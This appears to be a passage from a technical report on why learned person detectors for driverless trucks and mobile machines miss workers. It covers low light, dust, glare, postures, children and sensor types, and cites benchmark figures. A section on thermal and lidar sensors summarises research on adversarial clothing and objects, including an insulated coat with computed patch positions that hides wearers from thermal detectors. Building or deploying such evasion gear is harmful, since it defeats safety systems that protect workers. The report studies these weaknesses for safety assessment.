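A detector that passed its tests in a bright hall may later have to work in a dim aisle, facing low sun through a loading door, or with dust on its lens. Some researchers study such conditions by degrading existing pictures with software, which takes little effort and can be repeated exactly. Others expose a sensor to real darkness, rain or fog. This can take months, but it includes the camera's own response, which software has to simulate or leave out.

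### Degrading existing pictures

The usual software method comes from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). Hendrycks and Dietterich designed it for networks that assign one label to a whole picture. They applied 15 corruptions to each standard test picture at five severities, which produced 75 altered versions of it. Most of the corruptions imitate effects that have a physical cause. Shot noise occurs because light arrives as separate photons, impulse noise can come from bit errors, and motion blur appears when the camera moves quickly. Developers should not train on these corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how well a network performs on unfamiliar ones.

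Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish corruption robustness from adversarial robustness. Corruption robustness is the probability that a network labels a corrupted picture correctly, averaged over corruptions according to how often each occurs. Adversarial robustness is the lowest probability of a correct label that an attacker can cause with a small change designed for that network. The average would describe a detector in use only if each corruption were as frequent in the test as in the warehouse. The benchmark gives all 15 types of corruption equal weight, so frost counts as much as motion blur.

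Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, extended the method to detectors. Their main measure is mean performance under corruption (mPC):

mPC = (1/15) Σ_c (1/5) Σ_s P(c, s)

Here P(c, s) is the detector's average precision (AP) on pictures with corruption c at severity s. Dividing mPC by the AP on undisturbed pictures gives the share of performance the detector keeps. In 2019, Faster R-CNN kept 60 per cent on PASCAL VOC (fairly simple photographs), 50 per cent on COCO, and 33 per cent on the street pictures of Cityscapes, where many objects are small. These figures cover all kinds of objects, not just people. On COCO, a larger feature-extraction network raised the share from 50 to 57 per cent, while more elaborate box-prediction stages made almost no difference.

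Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, compared two widely used programs that both offer "Gaussian blur" at severity levels 1 to 5. At level 1, one program blurs the picture visibly and the other leaves it practically unchanged. A manufacturer's claim that a detector withstands "blur of severity 3" is therefore of little use unless it names the program.

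Becker and colleagues also simulated camera faults, such as an obstructed lens, a damaged sensor and memory errors, and tested them on YOLOv10 and three other recent detectors. Some of these faults made detection fail abruptly, which the standard corruptions do not represent. The measured distortion from a broken sensor was almost the same at all five severity levels, so a graded scale makes little sense for a fault that is either present or absent.

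### Losses for each disturbance

Recent results that cover only people come from search-and-rescue drones. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) trained three detectors on SARD, a set of drone pictures in which actors play injured or lost people. They chose each detector's confidence threshold on undisturbed pictures and kept it for every test, as the operator of a finished product would. The table shows the share of 1,097 people that each detector found at the highest of three severity levels.

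| Simulated disturbance | Faster R-CNN | RT-DETR | YOLOv11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 88.8% | 89.1% |
| Rain streaks | 77.8% | 84.0% | 85.5% |
| Glare | 62.9% | 64.6% | 66.6% |
| Standing water | 48.9% | 45.9% | 49.5% |
| Motion blur | 39.8% | 32.9% | 47.8% |
| Smoke | 30.3% | 31.9% | 39.1% |
| Firelight | 40.7% | 11.8% | 9.9% |
| Muddy water | 18.0% | 7.4% | 19.1% |
| Dust | 16.0% | 5.0% | 5.8% |
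| Low light | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

YOLOv11 found an average of 36 per cent of people across the nine disturbances. This average is misleading because the detector was almost unaffected by rain but useless in low light.

The low-light pictures had about one twenty-second of the original light, which Vinaykumar and Kamasani compare to a dim dusk exposure, not darkness. With a third of the original light, Faster R-CNN still found 42 per cent of people, RT-DETR 26 per cent and YOLOv11 18 per cent. A lower confidence threshold would not have helped at the highest severity, because AP, which covers all thresholds, was also practically zero.

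Rain and blur had very different effects on HERIDAL, a second set of drone pictures. The strongest motion blur left at most 0.3 per cent of people detected on HERIDAL, compared with 33 to 48 per cent on SARD. The software scaled the blur to the width of the picture, so it smeared each point across 100 pixels on HERIDAL and 16 on SARD, although most people were about the same size in pixels in both sets. The result of a blur test is therefore hard to apply to another camera unless the tester states how large the people appeared.

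These percentages do not give the miss rate of a truck's detector, because a worker 3 metres from a truck looks larger than most people in drone pictures and is seen from the side. But large losses also occur on surveillance pictures. *OD-VIRAT* (2025) reports that the AP of the transformer detector DETR fell below about 10 per cent under the strongest noise and motion blur, and that a later version, Deformable DETR, kept about a third of its AP.

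### Why detection fails and whether the system can notice

In low light, noise becomes larger relative to the signal. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons varies by about 100, or 1 per cent, from one picture to the next. With 1/22 of the light, it collects about 450 photons and varies by about 21, or nearly 5 per cent, so a faint edge between dark trousers and a dark floor may vanish. Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not establish whether this noise, the lower brightness or the bluish tint they added caused the zeros. If the lower brightness was the cause, amplifying the signal in the camera might largely solve the problem. Amplification would not help against noise, because it amplifies the noise too.

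A camera can also compensate for low light by keeping its shutter open longer, but this blurs moving people. Suppose a worker appears 350 pixels high, is 1.75 metres tall and walks across the view at 1.5 metres per second. The worker's image smears over 6 pixels in a 1/50-second exposure and over 30 pixels in a 1/10-second exposure. If the truck is standing still, the racks behind the worker stay sharp, so a program that measures the sharpness of the whole picture would not raise an alarm.

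Detection can fail in pictures much brighter than the black ones that are easy to recognise from average brightness. On HERIDAL, RT-DETR detected no one at the mildest low-light level, where average brightness was still about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) found that YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR all lost accuracy steadily as mixed corruptions became stronger. A designer therefore has no obvious point at which to declare a picture unusable.

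Glare saturates pixels, which then carry no detail. Software can count the saturated pixels, but the count may not show whether a person is hidden. A distant worker who occupies 40 by 120 pixels fills only about 1 per cent of a 640 by 640 picture, and a skylight or lamp might saturate as many pixels without hiding anyone. Glare can also cause false detections. On SARD, it raised Faster R-CNN's false alarms from 33 to 655, an increase that would cause many needless stops on a truck.

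Dust, smoke and fog block some of the light from a scene and scatter other light into the lens. Vinaykumar and Kamasani simulated this with the formula I = Jt + A(1 − t), where I is the brightness of the resulting image, J the brightness of the clear scene, t the share of the scene's light that reaches the lens and A the brightness of the haze. At the highest severity, t averaged about a quarter for both smoke and dust, and contrast across the whole picture was nearly the same, yet YOLOv11 found 39 per cent of people in smoke and 6 per cent in dust. A monitor that measured only contrast would have treated the two conditions as equally safe. Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not isolate the cause, which could be the brown colour, the texture of the haze or the grains they added near the lens.

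Dirt on the lens is too close to be in focus, so it appears as a blurred or dim patch rather than a distinct object. While the truck moves, the patch stays in the same place in the image as the scene shifts, so software can find it by comparing successive images. This does not work when the truck is parked, even though it may be about to drive towards someone hidden by the patch. The stereo-camera specification allows five seconds for reacting to dirt, in which time a truck moving at 2 metres per second would travel 10 metres.

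Some camera faults produce pictures that look normal. If a memory error makes the camera repeat an old picture of an empty aisle, the picture's brightness, sharpness and contrast will be normal. Numbering the pictures in sequence as they are taken would expose this fault. A designer could also mount a test marker on the truck, within the camera's view, and stop the truck whenever the software failed to find it. That would catch a dead camera or a completely fogged lens, but not glare over a worker elsewhere in the picture.

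The system also cannot rely on its own output to warn of a failure. In the SARD tests, the boxes that the detector still drew under a disturbance lay largely on the person, so it usually failed by missing people rather than by drawing visibly misplaced boxes.

### Real sensors in real weather

The most extensive physical tests come from agriculture. *Concept and Realization of a Novel Test Method* (Meltebrink, Ströer and colleagues, 2021) described an outdoor stand that moves a human-like target through a sensor's detection zone. *REDA* (Meltebrink, Komesker and colleagues, 2022) reported measurements with 15 systems from eight manufacturers, including lidars, radars, ultrasonic sensors and stereo cameras. The stand was in a field near the Teutoburg Forest in Germany for almost two years, according to Future Farming's *How safe are autonomous agricultural machines*.

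The target was a child-sized dummy made for car tests, which the researchers modified to meet the optical requirements of ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless trucks. They had first used a plain mannequin, but it did not reflect light as human skin does. The stand ran tests every three hours and whenever it rained or fog formed, while a weather station and a visibility meter recorded the conditions. It could move the sensors at up to 2 metres per second and the dummy at up to 2.3. Every six milliseconds it stored the dummy's position and whether the sensor reported an object.

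Meltebrink and colleagues used these records to map the area in which the sensor had actually detected the dummy, and compared it with the area set by the user. A gap inside the set area is a miss, and a detection outside it is a false alarm. A radar and a stereo camera each covered 20 square metres, but the radar's area was in separate pieces with gaps between them, while the camera's was continuous. To distinguish such cases, the researchers calculated compactness as 4π times the area divided by the square of its perimeter, which is 1 for a circle. The camera scored 0.82 and the radar 0.16.

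The researchers' worked example is a lidar that scans in a single plane. Its measured area matched the set area better with a reaction time of 80 milliseconds than with 320 milliseconds, during which the dummy could move about 70 centimetres. Fog with visibility below 200 metres enlarged the measured area because the lidar also reacted to the fog. But when the researchers overlaid the areas from several weather conditions, fog reduced their common area the most. The same disturbance can therefore cause both needless stops and missed detections.

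Each system went through more than 6,000 measurements, far more than any car in the night braking tests. But 6,000 independent measurements without a miss would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the miss rate is below about 0.05 per cent, and that limit is far higher than the stereo-camera specification allows. The published example also used a lidar with a single detection algorithm, so it is weak evidence about learned camera detectors, although the method would work for them too.

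Dust may affect learned detectors and laser scanners in opposite ways. In Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's *MOBILE MACHINES* (2025), a conference volume, Magnus Komesker and Christian Meltebrink describe a farm machine that drives in its own dust cloud. A laser scanner may detect so many particles that the machine keeps stopping and loses working time. A camera system may instead no longer recognise the shape of a person, which could lead to a death.

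*AdvSerial* (2026) measured the effect of poor light in a smaller physical test, in which a person in ordinary clothes walked between 5 and 30 metres from a camera in good and poor light. Poor light shortened the range over which the detectors worked reliably by 2 to 5 metres. A truck that needs 3 metres to stop could still stop in time if its detector normally worked reliably out to 15 metres, but might not if the detector's normal range was only 6 metres.

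Comparable published measurements from warehouses, mines and forklifts are hard to find. *The Hidden Challenges of AI Cameras*, a web page by the safety sensor company SEEN Safety, lists dirty or wet lenses, glare, strong backlight, fog and steam among the conditions in which a camera may not recognise pedestrians. It gives no miss rates, and the company may have a commercial interest in how buyers see cameras. ARRNet's *HRI Live Detection Test Procedure v1.2* (2025), written for farm robots, sets out repeated trials with a person at different distances, angles and light levels. A warehouse operator could copy these trials.

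German testers already examine visual systems, learned or otherwise, that warn operators of construction machines about people nearby. DGUV Test's *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026) require light between 50 and 80,000 lux and exclude heavy rain, dust, fog and smoke from the tests. The lower limit is brighter than the 10 and 20 lux at which two cars failed to brake for reflective strips. Testers make only spot checks under artificial light, although it is the normal condition in a warehouse. The principles require that the operator can clearly see when detection has stopped working, for instance because of the environment. A driverless truck has no operator, so it would have to stop itself.

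### Remedies and their effect outside the simulation

The easiest remedy is augmentation, adding altered pictures to the training data. Michaelis and colleagues repainted training pictures with the textures of random paintings so that the network would rely less on texture. Training on both the original and repainted pictures raised Faster R-CNN's mPC on Cityscapes from 12.2 to 17.2 per cent, with almost no loss on undisturbed pictures.

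They then trained on real daytime driving pictures and tested at night, where the same remedy raised AP only from 21.5 to 22.5 per cent. Their wider evidence that synthetic tests predict real conditions is also limited, because pictures labelled as rainy often showed only wet roads and the fog in their most demanding weather test was synthetic.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani added pictures at the two milder levels of low light to the training data. At the most severe level, which the detectors had not seen in training, recall rose from zero to 12 per cent for Faster R-CNN, 6 per cent for RT-DETR and 19 per cent for YOLOv11. Across the other disturbances, Faster R-CNN improved by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but YOLOv11 lost 1.9 and RT-DETR lost 4.3. RT-DETR also lost 3 points on undisturbed pictures, so the added training data would have made it worse in ordinary daylight.

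On 300 real night pictures from another drone dataset, YOLOv11 found 2 of 759 people before this training and 4 afterwards. Some of these misses probably come from the unfamiliar city scenes, but without a daytime test of the same places, it is unclear how many. Still, the 19-point gain in the simulation almost disappeared on real pictures. Making synthetic weather look more realistic may not close this gap. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, matches its rain and snow to statistics from real pictures, but warns that this does not show whether models would rank the same in real weather.

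A poor result in simulation is therefore a good reason to run a physical test, but simulation cannot replace physical testing even when the detector does well. None of these studies tested the same detector under matched simulated and physical versions of a disturbance, which would show how far simulation can be trusted.

A high-dynamic-range camera combines short and long exposures before the image reaches the network, so it can preserve detail in both a bright doorway and the dark aisle beside it. If a worker moves between exposures, the combined image may show a double outline. The camera also does not remove the effect of dirt on the lens. Manufacturers' dynamic-range figures do not measure how many more people a particular detector would find.

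Lamps on the truck help most at short range, because their light weakens with the square of the distance. A worker 3 metres away receives about 11 times as much light as one 10 metres away. But in dust, particles half a metre from the lamp receive 36 times as much light as the worker at 3 metres and can scatter it back into the lens. Lamps also light up reflective strips, which may have interfered with the cars' detection in the night tests. A thermal camera needs no lamp, but *WiSE-OD* (2025) found that detectors for infrared images also lose accuracy, especially when contrast falls.

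A manufacturer could instead restrict where the truck operates. Vinaykumar and Kamasani suggest measuring ambient light during a flight, and a truck could likewise slow down or stop when the light fell below the lowest level at which its detector had passed physical tests. This would protect people if the lamps in a hall failed. It would be less reliable in the gap between two racks, where a worker may stand in deep shadow while the truck's light meter still gives a normal reading.

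## Missed detection of crouching, lying, hidden and unusually equipped workers

Even in a well-lit aisle and with a clean lens, a detector may find a worker who is walking but miss one who is kneeling. The overall miss rate can hide this difference. Suppose a test set contains 980 workers who are standing or walking and 20 who are kneeling or lying down. The detector misses 10 people in each group, so its overall miss rate is 2 per cent, but it misses half of those kneeling or lying down. After an update, it misses 5 people in the first group and 15 in the second. The overall rate is still 2 per cent, but the detector now misses three-quarters of the workers who are kneeling or lying down.

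Many pedestrian benchmarks exclude the hardest cases from their main results. The usual "reasonable" subset, which Hasan and colleagues also used, excludes people who are largely hidden. The Caltech street dataset has a separate "heavy occlusion" category for people who are 20 to 65 per cent visible, and evaluations on the Daimler dataset include only fully visible people. A worker hidden from the waist down by a crate would not count towards the main figure on either dataset.

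### Hidden legs, still postures and side views

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the results of eight detectors by posture and by which of 17 body joints were visible. The study used 194,909 pedestrians in street pictures from 31 European cities. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, Cascade R-CNN missed 5.6 per cent of these people, YOLOv12-X missed 18.9 per cent, and the eight detectors missed 22.5 per cent on average. The table shows how many percentage points higher the miss rate was when a joint was hidden than when it was visible.

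| Hidden joint | Cascade R-CNN | YOLOv12-X | Average of eight detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right knee | 6.8 | 33.5 | 22.7 |
| Left hip | 5.7 | 25.5 | 17.9 |
| Left elbow | 4.3 | 16.2 | 12.8 |
| Left shoulder | 5.2 | 13.7 | 12.6 |
| Nose | 2.5 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

Hidden legs had the largest effect, which is a concern in warehouses, where pallets and low crates hide workers' legs. The figures do not isolate single joints, because an object that hides a knee usually hides the ankle too. The small effect of a hidden nose also partly reflects the direction people faced, because everyone who faces away from the camera has a hidden nose, and the detectors found people more reliably from behind than from the front.

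Some of the effect may come from the scoring, because a box around only the visible upper part of a body can fall short of the required IoU of 0.5. The scoring might also partly explain a result from Khoshkdahan and colleagues, who trained a smaller model, YOLOv12-S, further on street pictures. A hidden left ankle increased the model's miss rate by 32.7 percentage points before this training and by 20.9 points after it, while the overall miss rate rose from 19.8 to 22.9 per cent. The retrained version therefore found more people with a hidden ankle, but a manufacturer who compared only the overall rates would have rejected it.

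People who stood with straight legs close together were harder to detect than those with open legs or a bent knee, by 6.8 points on average. For YOLOv12-X, the miss rates work out at about 26 and 14 per cent. A worker standing still to read a shelf label would be in the first group. A crouching worker would be in the second, because any bend of more than 12 degrees counts as a bent knee. But the second group consists mostly of people walking, so its lower miss rate is not evidence that the detectors find people who crouch.

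The detectors also missed people seen from the side more often than people seen from the front or back, by 3.0 and 6.3 points. Workers crossing the aisle appear side-on to a truck's camera. Bent arms, typical of people carrying things, holding a phone or pushing a cart, lowered the miss rate by 4.9 points on average. Small loads may therefore not make people harder to detect, though a large box in front of the chest would hide the upper body.

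All these differences persisted among people more than 110 pixels tall, so small size does not explain them. They were smallest for Cascade R-CNN. When it kept every box regardless of confidence, it missed only 1.2 per cent of people, and no difference exceeded one percentage point except those for hidden legs. A manufacturer could therefore reduce the problem by choosing a good detector and a low confidence threshold. However, the study does not report false alarms, so it is unclear whether they would stop a truck with that setting too often for it to be usable.

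### Children and short adults

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured how often eight detectors miss children and adults. Two annotators judged the age of 20,115 people in four sets of street pictures, leaving out anyone who was largely hidden or less than 50 pixels tall. On average, the detectors missed 43.9 per cent of the children and 23.8 per cent of the adults. The next table shows the results for day and night separately.

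| Detector | Adults, day | Children, day | Adults, night | Children, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 4.5% | 25.0% | 7.3% | 33.8% |
| YOLOX | 10.8% | 40.8% | 17.8% | 54.9% |
| CSP | 28.6% | 46.9% | 63.4% | 76.1% |
| Average of eight | 18.8% | 41.3% | 37.7% | 63.2% |

By day, Faster R-CNN missed fewer than one adult in twenty but a quarter of the children. The night figures for children are less certain, because every detector's percentage is a multiple of 1/71, which suggests the sample contained only 71 children. On average, the detectors missed men and women at almost the same rate by day, but at night they missed 33.2 per cent of men and 36.6 per cent of women.

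Li and colleagues link the age gap to size, since both the children and the people the detectors missed tended to have small bounding boxes. Brandao's study, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), found that the 24 best methods then available all missed children more often than adults. It offers two further explanations, that training pictures contain few children and that children run, play and bend down more. The cause matters to a machine builder because, if it is size alone, the detector should find a child who comes close to the truck, but if the training data lack children, it may miss the child at any distance.

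Few children enter warehouses, though robots also work in shops and on farms, where children may be present. For industry, the result on children matters mainly because short or crouching adults also look small in the image. It is unknown whether detectors miss these adults as often as they miss children, since adults have different proportions and clothes.

### People on the ground

Public miss rates for fallen people seen from a vehicle are very hard to find. Two older papers describe the problem without measuring it. *Casualty Detection from 3D Point Cloud Data* (2018) notes that researchers had designed most methods for people standing or in a normal pose, and that too few recordings of bodies on the ground existed to train a network. In *Gun Source and Muzzle Head Detection* (2020), which analyses videos of shootings, a standard detector had trouble finding shooters who lay flat. The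 paper attributes this to a lack of such people in the training pictures.

Training on relevant images probably helps, since Vinaykumar and Kamasani's search-and-rescue detectors found most people in clear conditions. But a drone's camera captures the full length of a lying body from above. In an image from a camera near the floor, someone lying with their feet towards the truck appears as a shape perhaps half a metre wide and 30 centimetres high, with the head hidden behind the shoes.

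The closest thing to a suitable test from a vehicle is a dataset recorded in orchards. For *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2017) drove a tractor and a pickup truck towards people who stood, crouched, walked or stood up from a sitting position. They used mannequins for the dangerous scenes, in which a figure fell out of the tree line into the vehicle's path or was already lying across it. The dataset has 76,662 labelled images with people in them. They put the falling and lying mannequins, together with people on ladders, in a separate group of unusual poses, so that others can measure the miss rate for that group alone.

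People in unusual poses make up about one-seventeenth of the labelled people in the orange grove and one-sixth in the apple orchard. A detector that missed all of them and found everyone else would have a miss rate of about 6 per cent in the orange grove, lower than most of the rates in the street benchmarks, and about 17 per cent in the apple orchard. The overall miss rate therefore depends heavily on how many difficult poses the organisers chose to include.

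### A forklift in a working warehouse

The German project *PräVISION* (Börold, Freitag and colleagues, 2018) tested a learned detector on a real forklift. Two research institutes, the sensor maker SICK, the truck maker STILL and an accident insurer wanted to warn drivers of people nearby. They trained the network on images from a simulated warehouse, where every person's position is known and can be labelled automatically. The main sensor in the field tests was a depth camera with its own infrared light source, so the brightness of the hall affected it less than it would affect an ordinary camera.

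Börold and colleagues counted only people up to about 5 metres from the sensor. They accepted a box as correct at an IoU of just 0.1, so few of the misses can result from badly drawn boxes. Where a test had several runs, the table combines them.

| Test | Share of people found |
|---|---|
| Shirt or pullover, truck parked | 92.5% |
| Jacket, truck parked | 89.2% |
| Blue work suit, truck parked | 87.1% |
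| Reflective vest, truck parked | 84.7% |
| Unusual postures, truck parked | 86.1% |
| Partly hidden people, truck moving | 80.9% |
| Following a person in a dark hall | 97.3% |
| Following a person in a reflective vest in a dark hall | 85.9% |
| Driving past a person | 61.0% |
| Driving past a person in a reflective vest | 50.0% |

The evidence for the order of the outfits is weak, although the order looks plausible. Detection rates in the four runs with a shirt or pullover ranged from 85 to 98 per cent, a wider gap than that between the best and worst outfits. The result for partly hidden people is also hard to interpret, because the project team attributes it more to the truck's manoeuvres than to the obstacles. As the truck turned, people often ended up at the edge of the picture, where the detector worked worst. This also explains the low figures for driving past someone.

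In the test of unusual postures, three people walked around in front of the truck, tied their shoes and looked into a container. The detector missed one of them while they were bending down, then detected them again once they were bent over. The test's overall detection rate of 86.1 per cent obscures this failure because it combines a few pictures of someone bending with many of people upright. If bending down takes a second, a truck moving at 2 metres per second travels 2 metres in that time, and it needs 3 metres to stop.

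The network is many years old, and a current one would probably do better, but no more recent public field test appears to give separate results for posture and work clothing in a warehouse. The project team did not test anyone lying on the floor. It judged its methods not yet suitable for a safety function, partly because nobody had a procedure for assigning a performance level to machine learning.

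### Tests for construction machines

Running people over is the most common serious accident around mobile construction machines, according to *Kamerabasierte Personenerkennungssysteme* (2024), an information sheet from BG BAU, the German construction industry's accident insurer. Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health and the research company Construction Future Lab assessed learned detectors for the danger zone around these machines in *Bewertung von KI-basierten Personenerkennungsalgorithmen im Gefahrenbereich von Baumaschinen* (Waurich, Taesch and colleagues, 2024).

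The insurer BG BAU writes that cameras suitable for building sites recognise people in every posture. To qualify for its safety awards, these warning systems must pass a test based on DGUV Test's principles, which covers much less. A test person between 1.50 and 1.90 metres tall stands or kneels at 20 or more positions, once with a high-visibility vest and helmet and once without, and the system must detect them every time. However, the person always stands at the positions nearest the machine, and no trial has anyone lying down. In at least ten further positions, a pillar or board hides about a third of the person's body, but they are always standing. A system could therefore pass without ever detecting a worker who kneels beside the machine or behind a stack of boards.

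The number of trials is also small. At each of the 17 positions other than those nearest the machine, the person adopts two postures chosen at random from three standing and three kneeling ones. Testing each posture with and without the vest makes 68 trials, about 34 of them with the person kneeling. Even if the kneeling trials were independent, passing all of them would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the system misses fewer than about 8 per cent of kneeling people. That may be enough for a device that warns an operator, but a safety function needs far stronger evidence.

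There seem to be no public industrial data on miss rates for workers with other equipment, such as welding masks, breathing apparatus or full protective suits, or for workers carrying large loads. A welding mask hides the face and a loose suit hides the outline of the limbs, so there is reason to expect more misses, but nobody has shown how many more. A manufacturer may hold such data privately, and an assessor could ask for them.

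Collecting the data would be laborious because the conditions must be tested in combination. Four postures, three viewing directions, four degrees of concealment, five outfits and three distances make 720 combinations. A tester would need 299 independent trials of each combination without a miss to show with 95 per cent confidence that its miss rate is below 1 per cent, or about 215,000 trials in total. DGUV Forum, a magazine of the German accident insurers, accepts that nobody can test every scenario an AI system may meet. Testers would have to choose the combinations that pose the greatest risk.

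### Why rare postures carry much of the risk

A worker who kneels to clear a jam is close to the moving parts, looks at the jam instead of the machine, and needs time to stand up. Someone who lies injured may not be able to move at all. Suppose workers on the floor account for 1 per cent of encounters with a truck, and the detector misses 50 per cent of them but only 1 per cent of standing workers. Suppose also that 95 per cent of the standing workers it misses get out of the way in time, but only 10 per cent of those on the floor do. In 10,000 encounters, the truck would hit about 45 people on the floor and 5 who were standing, so 1 per cent of the encounters would cause about 90 per cent of the injuries.

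The required performance level depends partly on whether people can escape the hazard. For a truck that could kill, the requirement rises from PL d to PL e if people cannot get away. A designer who assumes that everyone can step aside may therefore set the requirement too low for the people the detector is most likely to miss.

### How conventional sensors respond to low bodies

A laser scanner can detect a worker without recognising their posture. If it scans 150 millimetres above the floor, its beams hit the shins of a standing worker, the thighs of a kneeling one and the torso of one lying across the aisle. A welding mask or a large load does not affect this. The scanner also triggers a stop for a crate in its detection zone, whether or not someone is behind the crate. However, it cannot detect a worker behind a rack beside the route until the worker steps out.

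Its weakness is that it covers only one height. An arm flat on the floor may lie below the beams, and a worker who leans over a conveyor into the truck's path may be entirely above them. A camera has both people in view, and a well-trained detector might find them.

A light curtain at the entrance to a robot cell cannot detect a worker who has already passed through and is kneeling behind a machine, because no beam touches them. Their safety then depends on the operator, who must check that the cell is empty before letting the robot restart. A learned detector covering the inside of the cell could help with that check, provided it can detect someone who is kneeling and half hidden.

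## Whether thermal, depth or combined sensors remove the weakness

A machine builder can make a learned detector less dependent on how people look by giving it temperature or distance data instead of, or as well as, ordinary pictures. A printed colour pattern has little effect on such data. But each new sensor has its own blind spots, and the detector can still miss a person the sensor recorded clearly.

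### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that surfaces emit because of their temperature. It works in complete darkness, and coloured ink hardly shows in its images. A person stands out only if their skin or clothing is warmer or colder than the background. In a hall at 20 °C, a worker's face is usually more than 10 degrees warmer than the wall behind it, but beside a furnace or on a very hot day the difference can disappear. Ordinary window glass blocks the infrared radiation it records, so a thermal camera cannot detect a worker behind a glass door.

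Insulating clothes can also make people harder for thermal detectors to find. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Infrared Invisible Clothing*, made a shirt with pieces of aerogel, a very light insulating material, arranged like the squares of a QR code. It lowered the AP of a thermal version of YOLOv3 by 64.6 per cent, compared with 28.3 per cent for a random arrangement and 22.8 per cent for clothing that insulated the wearer completely. The full-insulation result may matter most to a warehouse operator, because workers in cold stores wear thick insulated suits to keep warm.

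The aerogel was on the outside of that shirt and looked odd. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) hid it inside an ordinary-looking coat. They used 36 patches, each 6 centimetres square, and computed their positions on a three-dimensional model of a clothed person. Eight volunteers turned on the spot 3, 5 or 7 metres from a thermal camera. The researchers took 6,000 images from 100 videos, 2,000 for each of three types of clothing, and ran YOLOv9 on them.

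| Clothing | People missed indoors | People missed outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coat | 7.1% | 8.4% |
| Coat with patches placed at random | 26.5% | 23.0% |
| Coat with patches in computed positions | 80.1% | 76.9% |

The attack weakened beyond about 8 metres, and also above about 30 °C, when the patches became almost as warm as the body. Such heat does not protect the person, however, because it also makes them harder to tell from the background. All the miss rates would probably be lower on a truck that used a lower confidence threshold, since the test ignored any box with a confidence below 0.7.

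Even the randomly placed patches more than doubled the miss rate. Padding, tool vests and other clothing that insulates unevenly might have a similar effect, and a manufacturer would have to test for it. A supervisor could spot most of the printed clothes made for visible-light attacks, but not this coat. Xiaolin Hu co-wrote both thermal studies, so they do not independently confirm each other.

### Sensors that measure distance

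A stereo camera measures distance by comparing two pictures taken from slightly different positions. If the lenses are 10 centimetres apart and the focal length is 800 pixels, a point 3 metres away shifts by about 27 pixels between the pictures, and a point 10 metres away by 8. A one-pixel error therefore changes the measured distance by about 11 centimetres at 3 metres and by more than a metre at 10. A bold print on a shirt tends to help, because the software needs texture to match the pictures. Blank walls and rows of identical rack posts can cause missing or wrong matches. Like an ordinary camera, a stereo camera needs ambient light unless it has its own lamp, and dirt on either lens can spoil the measurement.

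A time-of-flight camera times the reflections of its own infrared light, as a laser scanner does, but for a whole picture at once. It works in a dark hall, but sunlight contains the same wavelengths and can make the reflection undetectable. Very dark and shiny surfaces cause the same trouble as for a scanner, and light from a shiny surface may also take a longer route back, which makes the surface appear too far away.

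Lidar uses the same principle with laser beams and has a longer range. It works in complete darkness, and some versions tolerate dust and rain, according to Netzwerk Baumaschinen's *Personen-/Objektdetektion, Warnung in Gefahrenbereichen* (2026), a German industry guide for mobile machines. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of lidar, radar and camera failures by Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), lists fog, light-absorbing surfaces and interference from other lidars as problems for lidar. Interference could matter where a whole fleet shares a hall. The beams also spread apart with distance. If neighbouring scan lines are one degree apart, three or four of them hit a 30-centimetre-high person lying on the floor 5 metres away, but only one or two do at 10 metres.

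Radar measures distance with radio waves. Netzwerk Baumaschinen describes it as reliable in mud, dust, smoke, fog and heavy rain. It gives a range of up to 20 metres and a delay of about 50 milliseconds, in which a truck moving at 2 metres per second travels 10 centimetres. But rough ground can cause false alarms, and radio waves that bounce between reflecting surfaces produce "ghost" objects. Steel racks provide many such surfaces. Radar software filters out unwanted echoes, and Possenti and colleagues note that a faulty filter can also discard echoes from real objects.

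### A protected zone or a trained network

The same distance sensor can serve either a detector that classifies objects or a simple zone detector, such as a laser scanner. A zone detector has no "person" category, so no pattern or shape can make it mistake a worker for something else. An attacker would have to disrupt the measurement, for instance with a mirror-like or extremely dark surface, or by sending false signals to the sensor. *OBJVanish* (2025), a study of attacks on lidar, notes that sending false signals requires special equipment and expertise.

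Both laser and ultrasonic zone detectors of this kind already meet high safety requirements. Netzwerk Baumaschinen reports that the first ultrasonic systems with PL d are available for off-highway machines. Ultrasonic sensors measure the echo of a sound pulse, so the object's colour doesn't affect them. However, their usual range is about 3 metres, which is the full stopping distance of the truck in the earlier examples.

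The other kind of detector uses a trained network to decide which measured points belong to a person. The network can fail even when the measurements are good. Some lidar networks did so in the overhead-crane study, as did Börold and colleagues' depth-camera detector when a person bent down.

Researchers have also computed objects that cause errors in such networks. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on lidar, describes a specially shaped object that a network fails to detect, although it detects an ordinary object of similar size, and another that makes the network miss the vehicle carrying it. In *LiDAttack* (2024), an object placed beside the target makes the network miss the target or assign it to the wrong category. *OBJVanish* comes closest to the case of a worker. It changes the attributes of computer models of pedestrians, or combines the pedestrians with objects,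 and tests in a driving simulator whether lidar networks still detect them. Such a simulation can reveal a weakness in a network but does not provide a miss rate for real people.

These attacks change the shape that the lidar records, but the lidar still detects an object. A truck that stopped for anything in its path would therefore normally stop for the disguised object, but it would also make the needless stops that a learned detector is meant to avoid. If the truck may pass close to something because a network has classified it as a crate, a wrong classification can again lead to a collision, whichever sensor supplied the data.

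### One design against two cameras

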